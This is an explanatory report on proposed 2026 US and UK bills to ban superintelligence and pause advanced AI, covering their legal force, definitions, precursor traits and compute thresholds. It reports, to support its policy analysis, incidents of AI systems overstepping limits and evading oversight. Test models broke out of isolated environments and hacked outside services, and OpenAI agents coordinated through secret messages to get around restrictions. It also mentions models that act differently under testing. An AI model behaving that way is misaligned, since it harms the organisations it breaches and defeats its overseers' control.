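# The legal status of proposed national bans and pauses on advanced AI, and the obstacles to them

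## The proposals so far and the legal acts they depend on

In September 2026, US and UK legislators introduced bills that would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most fields. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sponsor the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, sponsors the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The US bill would also halt work on "advanced AI systems", broadly those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, until a new federal department has safety rules in place.

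As of early December 2026, both texts are still bills and have no legal force, so a company that starts training a more powerful model would not violate either one.

### Bans and pauses, development and deployment

A ban has no end date, while a pause, which American legislators usually call a moratorium, ends on a given date or when a stated condition is met. The US bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and place a pause on advanced AI systems until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

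A future majority in Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban by passing another law, because no Congress can bind a later one. Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the practical difference is that lifting the ban would take a new act of Congress, while the pause would end without one.

The proposals also differ in who could end the pause. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the executive branch could end it by staffing the department and writing the rules, or prolong it by doing neither. An earlier Sanders proposal, the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), would stop construction of new data centers (the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI) until Congress passes legislation to safeguard the public from AI. Only Congress could satisfy that condition, so if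 it could not agree on safeguards, the moratorium would continue indefinitely and could last as long as a ban.

The bills also distinguish stages in the life of a system. Development means training a model and modifying it afterwards. Deployment means putting it to use, usually by releasing it to customers. The UK bill adds operation, which means running a system that already exists. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the bill's introduction, covers all three stages. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, wrote the bill that Sobel introduced.

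A rule that covered only deployment would let a company train any model it liked as long as it didn't release it. Such a rule would not have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, because those models were still being tested. The pause in the US bill therefore covers development as well as deployment. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is a shorter round of extra training on an existing model) or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could apparently stay there.

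### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

Calls for a pause came well before calls for a ban. In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". The signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers back to this passage. There was no general pause or moratorium during the six months.

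In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. The statement covered a kind of system that nobody had yet built, rather than the next generation of models, and dropped the 2023 letter's six-month limit. Because it named conditions for lifting the prohibition, it falls somewhere between a ban and a pause. The US bill of 2026 separates the two and applies them to different systems.

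On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the UK government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). On 25 March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced their data center moratorium. It would stop construction in the United States and ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards.

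The sponsors of both September bills cite a series of incidents as grounds for acting. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. It later acknowledged that they had got into four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology. Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company.

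Sanders and Casar announced their bill in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which relies heavily on the OpenAI case. According to the release, more than 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Sobel had used the same incident in July to argue that every delay in international talks increases the danger of AI that nobody can control.

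The three companies' incidents differed more than Sanders's office suggests by attributing them all to AI "escaping human control". According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. In those two cases the models didn't need to break out of anything, although they then broke into systems they had no permission to enter.

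The models involved in the incidents were existing products and prototypes, and nobody has claimed that they exceeded people in most fields. The incidents therefore bear most directly on the pause, and on the part of the US bill that would outlaw "precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence, such as an ability to subvert shutdown commands. They support the ban less directly, through the argument that companies that cannot contain today's models should not try to build much stronger ones. Casar made roughly that case when he said that Congress should ban AI systems "too powerful to control". Someone who thinks that careless test design caused the July failures could accept every reported fact and prefer a rule about testing.

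Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Unlike a ban, which would apply without any such order, the bill would let developers keep building until the government intervened.

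Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the bill was introduced that day, but Sanders's office was still calling it "forthcoming", and only a press release and a one-page summary were public. Sanders formally introduced the Senate version on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version on 24 September. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas accounts of the introduced bill refer to systems that exceed it. If the bill passed, courts would apply the enacted text, not the summary.

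Sobel introduced the UK bill on 8 September. Figueiredo (2026) reported that day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government had already indicated it would not support a ban, though it was "exploring" narrower action. A letter from more than 70 parliamentarians a week later did not change its position. Meanwhile, some of the people building the technology had begun asking for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation, which is well short of what Sanders and Sobel want.

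By the end of November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He proposed an international agreement built on four guardrails, none of which is a ban on building superintelligence. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them as human control over AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

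### What legal force each act has

Almost nothing in that history has legal force, but some of the acts are much closer than others to binding developers.

Speeches, open letters, petitions, public statements and parliamentary debates are not legally binding. A minister has to answer a question like Lord Hunt's, but the answer does not commit the government to legislate. A company's promises about its own conduct are usually not binding either, unless a contract or some other law attaches consequences to them. Sanders's office complains that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Amodei has since announced a halt to development of Anthropic's most advanced models, shortly before Sanders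 spoke in the Senate in December. The halt may well have more practical effect than any bill so far, but Anthropic can end it at any time and its competitors do not have to join it.

A non-binding resolution is a formal vote in which legislators state an opinion. In Congress, one chamber can adopt a simple resolution, and both together can adopt a concurrent resolution. Neither kind goes to the president or can impose a duty on a company. A joint resolution, by contrast, normally goes to the president and becomes law in the same way as a bill. In the House of Commons, MPs who are not ministers can propose a motion in time set aside for backbenchers, but the government does not have to act on the result. Even a unanimous vote for a ban would not change the law. The debate on the risks of advanced AI scheduled for 19 November 2026, sponsored by Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, took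 place in backbench time. It was the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

A bill is only a proposal until it is enacted, but it is easy to mistake for law because its sponsors write it in the form the law would take, with definitions, offences and prison terms. A bill introduced in Congress gets a number and is usually referred to a committee, which may do nothing with it. Any bill still pending when a Congress ends expires, and the present Congress ends in early January 2027. In the UK, a private member's bill (one introduced by an MP who is not a minister) expires if Parliament has not passed it by the end of the session.

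A superintelligence ban passed by only one chamber of Congress, even unanimously, would not bind anyone. The US Constitution requires the House and the Senate to pass the same text and present it to the president. The Supreme Court has enforced this requirement strictly, and in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it struck down a provision that let one chamber overturn an executive decision. A vote in one chamber would still matter politically, and a sensible company might start preparing to comply.

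Only a statute changes the legal position of people who never agreed to it. In the United States, a bill becomes a statute when both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. In the UK, a bill needs royal assent, normally after both Houses have passed it. Once in effect, a statute binds everyone it covers and sets its own penalties. Under the US bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

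A regulation is a rule that a government department makes under a power given by a statute, and it tells companies in more detail than the statute what they must do. It binds companies much as the statute does but ranks below it, and a court can set aside a regulation that exceeds the power the statute gave. The Sanders–Casar bill would rely heavily on regulation. The head of the new department would adjust the computing threshold every year, and the pause could not end until the department had written its safety rules, so the length of the pause would depend on officials.

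Presidents also issue executive orders, which mainly direct federal agencies. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

A court judgment applies existing law to a dispute and binds the parties. If it includes an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it, a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. No other legal act binds an individual developer so directly. But a judge needs a law to apply, and neither country has a statute that prohibits building superintelligence as such.

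### The Senate speech of 2 December 2026

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and that its rapid, unregulated development threatened the existence of the human race. The speech had no legal force, but the phrase can mislead because "national emergency" is also a term in a federal statute, where it has legal consequences.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can declare a national emergency. He does so by proclamation, which he must send to Congress and publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The declaration only lets him use emergency powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, and he must specify which ones he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which he can veto. So the president could use a declaration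 about AI to stop a company from training a model only if one of those statutes allowed it.

Trump has given little sign of wanting to try. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Sanders called AI a national emergency to argue for legislation, not to claim the power for himself. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him as saying that AI was an emergency "in my view" and demanded "IMMEDIATE and bold action from Congress".

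In the speech, Sanders also pointed to recent disruptions in air travel, banking and email, and to a several-day outage in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He cited Burnham's statement that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He described an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system as the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government.

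These events do not all call for the same remedy, because people who use AI as a tool in an attack pose a different problem from an agent that breaks into a system without being told to. Burnham told MPs that the people or group behind a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them. A ban on superintelligence would do little about criminals using existing models, though a pause might limit how capable the next generation of those tools becomes. The Australian case fits the sponsors' argument better, since they worry most about AI that acts outside human control.

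The current bill will expire in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The new bill will have a new number and start the legislative process from the beginning.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

No country appears to have enacted a ban on artificial superintelligence as of early December 2026. This is fairly easy to establish for the United States and the UK. The Standard reported in November that neither the Senate nor the House bill had become law. The UK bill lacks government support, and private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. It is less certain for the rest of the world, because a broader law could contain a prohibition under another name. ControlAI said in September that it was working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar bans, which suggests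 that those efforts had not yet produced a bill.

The table covers the bans and pauses before the two legislatures. The published draft of the data center bill leaves its number and committee blank.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Committee or stage | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 (US Senate): ban and pause | Bernie Sanders | Introduced 23 September 2026 | Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Referred to committee; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress |
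| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 (US House): ban and pause | Greg Casar | Introduced 24 September 2026 | Committee on Oversight and Government Reform | Referred to committee |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK House of Commons): ban | Alex Sobel | Introduced 8 September 2026 | Private member's bill, introduced | Government declined to support it, September 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US): pause on building data centers | Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Announced 25 March 2026 | Draft text published | Announcement by its sponsors |

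## What the bills would ban and how they define it

Neither US nor UK law has a settled meaning for "superintelligence", so each bill supplies its own definition, which a court would apply instead of the word's everyday meaning. That everyday meaning has also become less reliable. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence that didn't define the term might cover every chatbot.

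*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field's terminology, says that definitions affect whether authorities can enforce a law. The US bill's main test compares a system's abilities with those of people, while the UK bill's test concerns what a system could do to the state, regardless of its intelligence.

### The US definition

Under the US definition, a system is superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their wording between the summary they published on 3 September and their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Associated Press received the bill before the sponsors released it, and described its definition in the Los Angeles Times the same day.

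| Source | Cognitive test | Destruction or disempowerment test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance across most domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
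| Associated Press account of the bill, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The introduced bill therefore appears to use "exceeds". The change matters because many researchers expect a stage at which AI equals people without surpassing them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls this stage artificial general intelligence and uses "superintelligence" for what comes after it. The permanent ban would start at general intelligence under "match or exceed", but under "exceeds" the cognitive test would not cover a system that only equalled people. The bill's other provisions might still prohibit such a system.

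That gap could turn out to be narrow. A company can run thousands of copies of a program that is as good as a competent engineer, around the clock. A court would have to decide whether such a group "exceeds" human performance when no single copy does, unless the statute specified this.

Two other parts of the cognitive test are open to argument, namely which humans a system is compared with and how to count "most domains". A system could beat the average adult in most academic subjects and still lose to a specialist in every one of them. The count of domains depends on how finely human knowledge is divided. None of the three accounts mentions a list of domains or a human benchmark. If the enacted text had neither, a developer would struggle to know whether a system was banned, which is also a constitutional problem for a criminal law.

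The phrase "can easily be modified" would have extended the ban to systems that fall just short of the definition. Developers often train a model not to use an ability it still has, and someone with a copy of the model can sometimes undo this with a little more training. Neither the release nor the Associated Press account includes the phrase, but both are short, so it may still be in the bill.

The second test does not compare the system with people, so a system with one overwhelming skill could meet it. The words "plan and execute" narrow the test, because they exclude a program that only drew up a plan for human attackers. The example in the release broadens it, because a system that could overthrow one government would count as able to disempower humanity. The September summary was broader still, including "undermining" the government, which a hostile prosecutor might stretch to cover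 propaganda, but the release left that word out.

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, included long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, alongside superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of legislation. The accounts of the Sanders–Casar cognitive test don't mention autonomy, so a system that only answered questions could qualify if its answers were good enough.

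### The UK definition

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI draft the UK bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had published its proposal by 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill. The text introduced in Parliament may differ in detail from ControlAI's draft.

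Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must be possible because the system can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they carry out their functions. These authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police.

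Each part of that definition has its own effect:

- An "AI system" is any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This is broad enough to include most modern machine learning.
- "Can cause" means that no damage has to have happened. The UK test describes an outcome, but a system meets it by being capable of that outcome.
- The damage has to come from defeating the authorities. An AI that could design a devastating crop disease might threaten national security without getting past any soldier or police officer, and on a strict reading it would fall outside.
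- The five verbs vary a great deal in strength. "Neutralise" suggests that the police can no longer function, whereas ordinary burglars "circumvent" them every night. The requirement of serious damage to national security has to do most of the work of keeping minor cases out.
- Parliament and the courts are not on the list of authorities.

The US and UK definitions could cover different systems. A research system that outperforms scientists in nearly every field, but runs on an isolated computer and can only print text, would meet the US cognitive test. Under the UK draft, the company that built it could argue that the system cannot reach the army or the police, and a prosecutor would reply that isolation doesn't change its capabilities. A specialised hacking system that can shut down military and police communications, but can't do arithmetic or write a letter, would probably meet the UK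 definition. It would fail the US cognitive test, and would meet the destruction test only if shutting down communications were enough to overthrow a government.

Sobel earlier argued for an amendment to UK law with a similar definition. It defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The "and" means that a system would have had to meet all three conditions. The later draft drops international stability and any explicit requirement of autonomy, so it covers more systems.

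### The US bill's precursor characteristics

The US bill would also outlaw systems that are not superintelligent. Its term for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the text names six, as Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine. One is enough to make a system unlawful. Schlangen and Roll Call between them identify five:

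1. The capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.
2. The ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers.
3. The capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to help someone design them.
4. The capacity to deceive humans.
5. The capacity to modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists it among the capabilities the bill would prohibit, and the sponsors include it among the dangerous capabilities that the new department would oversee removing. All the entries except the first paraphrase the bill, so a word or two of the statutory text could considerably change what they cover.

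No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait. The ban on development would cover the company that trains the system, and the ban on funding would cover its investors. The ban on possession would reach much further, because some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and every person with a copy possesses one. The ban on deployment covers internal as well as external use, so a company could not avoid it by using a model only in its own laboratory. This matters most for the first trait, since a model that speeds up AI research is most useful in its developer's own research.

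Congress has banned things by their features before. In 1994 it prohibited certain semi-automatic guns, some by make and model and others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers responded by selling very similar rifles without the listed features. AI developers would find it harder to do the same, because the listed traits are abilities that come with a generally capable model, and a company can't simply remove them. Under its features test, the 1994 law also banned a rifle that took a detachable magazine only if it had at least two of the listed features, while a single trait is enough under the AI bill.

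It is less clear whether the six traits are the whole definition or only examples. If any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence counts, then better memory or better reasoning might count, and the ban would have no obvious lower limit. If only the six count, the phrase "could lead to" adds little to the definition.

### Resources, skills and accelerants in the UK bill

The UK draft also covers precursors, but most of its rules address actions that make AI more dangerous, and owning a system with a dangerous ability is not in itself an offence. ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, with separate rules for each.

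**Resources** are measurable inputs that are essential to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one and could add others. The government would designate major suppliers, such as companies that rent out AI chips, and publish a register of them. Each designated supplier would have to record who its customers were, how much computing power each received and, as far as it knew, what they wanted it for. It would also have to report its total capacity and largest customers to the government regularly. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its computers to commit an offence under the act. The scheme resembles the rules under which banks report suspicious payments. The draft does not cap computing power or require a licence to use it.

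**Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money on a large scale, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The system must be able to do these things without meaningful human direction, so a tool that only helps a human hacker would not have the hacking skill.

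Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvements in these skills, meaning those that an expert in evaluating AI would consider a meaningful increase in what the system can do. The precautions would include filtering training data, making sure training does not reward the skills, and managing other abilities likely to carry over into them. Before issuing the rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written assessment of the threats, the evidence that the precautions would work, and the reasons for thinking they went no further than necessary. The assessment would need a review at least every six months.

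**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and makes it a crime to pursue it intentionally. It describes this as getting AI systems to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code could therefore stay within the law if its engineers approved the plan at every stage. The draft does not specify how closely they would have to read what they approve. The subsection defining material autonomy also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the previous subsection, an error Parliament would need to correct.

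Schlangen points out that the US bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The UK draft doesn't use the term, but its definition of automated research covers much the same process in far more detail.

The UK skill rules could still stop a lot of ordinary work. Under section 7, activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill count as "facilitating" the development of superintelligence, which is itself an offence. It is no defence that the developer meant well or that the work was a side effect of other research. A British security company that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks, to find flaws before criminals did, could fall under this rule. So could a company that tried to build a better programming model, because a model that writes better software usually also gets better at finding flaws in it. The draft binds government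 bodies as well as companies, but it applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, and most of the largest developers are American.

### Testing Anthropic's models against the US list

Anthropic's Claude models are a useful test of how much the US list covers, because both Anthropic and an outside evaluator have published findings on them.

The evidence on the first trait, AI research, comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In early November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development, as Reason reports.

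If the earlier rate of progress was 1, the current rate is 2, and AI use accounts for more than half of the increase, then the rate without AI would be below 1.5. AI is therefore speeding up Anthropic's progress by more than a third, and doubling it if AI use explains the whole increase. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add together, and it ignores any help AI was already giving in the earlier period.

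Under the bill's test, a court might well find that doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but a one-third increase is more doubtful. Schlangen argues that this hardly matters, because the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, and "greatly" does not qualify that word. Whether that argument works depends on how much of the research the system must automate. Claude could automate many steps in "the process" of research without automating the process, if people still choose the questions and judge the results. METR's estimate also concerns tasks with clear goals, which leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. It describes progress across a company, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular system had the required capacity.

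The hacking trait is easier to establish, because MeriTalk reported three break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's explanation that the test environment was online by mistake would help it argue that the models didn't escape, but would do little to show that they can't hack.

Whether a model has the weapons trait depends on what counts as help. A model that explains textbook chemistry gives some help to a beginner but none to an expert. Evaluators usually compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, but Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention such a comparison or a minimum amount of help. The sponsors claim in their release that models "can create never-before-seen viruses", but don't make clear whether they mean biological or computer viruses.

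Deception may be the broadest trait on the list. Nearly every chatbot can write a convincing lie on request or bluff in a card game. If that counts as deception, Claude and almost every competing product, including many small ones, have the trait. A narrower reading would cover only systems that mislead their own operators in pursuit of some goal, which is closer to what worries the sponsors.

Whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on what its "functions" are. A model in ordinary use does not change its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. But companies often run models as agents with access to files, and an agent that edits its own instructions or writes itself a new tool has arguably modified how it functions.

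The incidents the sponsors cite involve break-ins rather than refusals to switch off, so they are weak evidence about whether Claude would resist being shut down.

Claude therefore very probably has at least one listed trait, hacking, and has a second if the bill covers deception in the ordinary sense. One trait is enough, so uncertainty about the others would not exempt Claude.

### The argument over whether the bill outlaws AI already in use

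Schlangen reaches the same conclusion from the sponsors' release, in which they say that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now. Schlangen's more fundamental objection is that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it had harmed no one.

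The pause would apparently spare models already on the market, but the ban on precursors, as Schlangen describes it, has no such exception, so it could make those models unlawful.

The sponsors seem to intend the bill to cover existing abilities. Casar said in the release that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as the ability to develop biochemical weapons or to develop new AI in place of humans. On that view, these abilities are already dangerous, and waiting for harm would defeat the bill's purpose. Similarly, possessing a nerve agent can be a crime even if the person never releases it.

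Casar has also played down the bill's scope, telling reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The release partly supports a narrower reading. It says the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities but the "destruction" of superintelligence, which suggests that a company could keep an existing model after removing the dangerous capability.

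That answer works better for some traits than for others. A developer can filter weapons research out of the training data without making a model much worse at writing letters. Removing the ability to do AI research is harder, because that research consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, and companies sell their models to do those things. Removing it could mean giving up the product's main use. The sponsors could meet the objection by narrowing the definition, for example to systems that conduct AI research without human direction, as the UK draft does. Casar has since shown interest in a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement alone.

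### Capability tests, outcome tests and compute thresholds

To ban a technology that doesn't exist yet, legislators have to choose something for officials to measure. The two bills use three kinds of measure, and each uses more than one.

Capability tests, such as the US cognitive test and the precursor list, apply to what a system can do, regardless of its size or how it was built. An evaluator can run the test only once there is a system to test, so a developer whose system fails has already done what the law forbids. Developers can predict some abilities from smaller models or check for them partway through training, but others appear unexpectedly. Tests also miss abilities that nobody thinks to look for, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The people best placed to run the tests usually work for the developer, which has the most to lose from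 a bad result. Independent evaluators such as METR can do some of this work if the developer gives them access.

Outcome tests like the UK definition come closest to what legislators fear. They also age well, because "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" will mean much the same in ten years, however AI changes. But nobody can test directly whether a system could defeat the army or the police. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that it could, using expert opinion and perhaps classified evidence, and the defence would call its own experts. ControlAI's draft deals with this by attaching duties to resources and skills, which are easier to measure, so most enforcement would probably never involve the definition of superintelligence.

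A compute threshold is the only one of the three that a developer can apply reliably before training starts. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the 10^25 threshold that triggers the US pause. The company renting out the chips can roughly check the total, because it knows how many chips the customer has and for how long.

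The figure doesn't measure how well the developer used the computing power. Better methods let companies reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable systems through. It also catches large models that pose no particular danger. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 set its threshold for advanced systems at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold, and allowed a different definition if the Secretary of Energy proposed one by rule and Congress approved it. Revising the number helps only with advances that officials know about. A developer with an unpublished and much more efficient method could stay below the threshold, and the government might learn what the system could do only after someone had built and tested it.

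## What the bills would pause, license and punish

The ban on superintelligence targets systems that nobody has built, but the pause in the US bill would affect companies that are training models now. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start as soon as the bill became law. A permanent licensing system would replace the pause when it ended. The UK bill has no equivalent pause.

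### The computing threshold

A developer can check a planned model against the 10^25 threshold with the estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer first runs the text through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, that gives:

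6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The pause would cover this model. If its developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the pause would not apply, though the two models would probably perform about equally well.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the threshold, yet its developer reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. The formula also leaves out most of the later training, in which a model generates answers that are then scored. Developers now spend heavily on that stage, so the statute would need to specify whether it counts.

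The threshold is not especially high by the industry's standards. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, the 200-billion-parameter model would need about 8.3 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 10,000 chips. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $17 million, which companies much smaller than OpenAI or Google could easily afford.

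Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, and extrapolating from that rate gives more than 60 by now. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10^25 threshold. A developer whose general-purpose model passes it must notify the European Commission and take on extra safety duties, but can continue training.

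The annual adjustment would have to lower the US threshold steadily to keep up with better training methods. If developers needed a third as much computing each year as the year before to reach a given ability, the equivalent of 10^25 operations would be about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules. The first adjustment might come late, because the department must first be set up and given a head.

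### What would stop and what could continue

The pause would stop companies from training, modifying or releasing covered systems, but would apparently not apply to models already on the market. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot and would mostly affect the next generation of models.

This makes the release date very important. A company that finished a model the week before the pause but hadn't released it would have to withhold it, while a rival already selling an equally powerful model could continue. Because a bill usually takes weeks or months to pass both chambers, companies would see the deadline coming, and some might release models early, with less testing than planned. Congress could reduce that temptation by setting an earlier cut-off, such as the day the bill was introduced.

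The limit on modification would affect far more people than the limit on training, because the threshold applies to the computing that went into the whole system, not to the computing used to modify it. Someone who downloaded a model above the threshold and fine-tuned it for an afternoon on a rented machine would use a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations but would still be modifying a covered system. University researchers routinely do this kind of fine-tuning.

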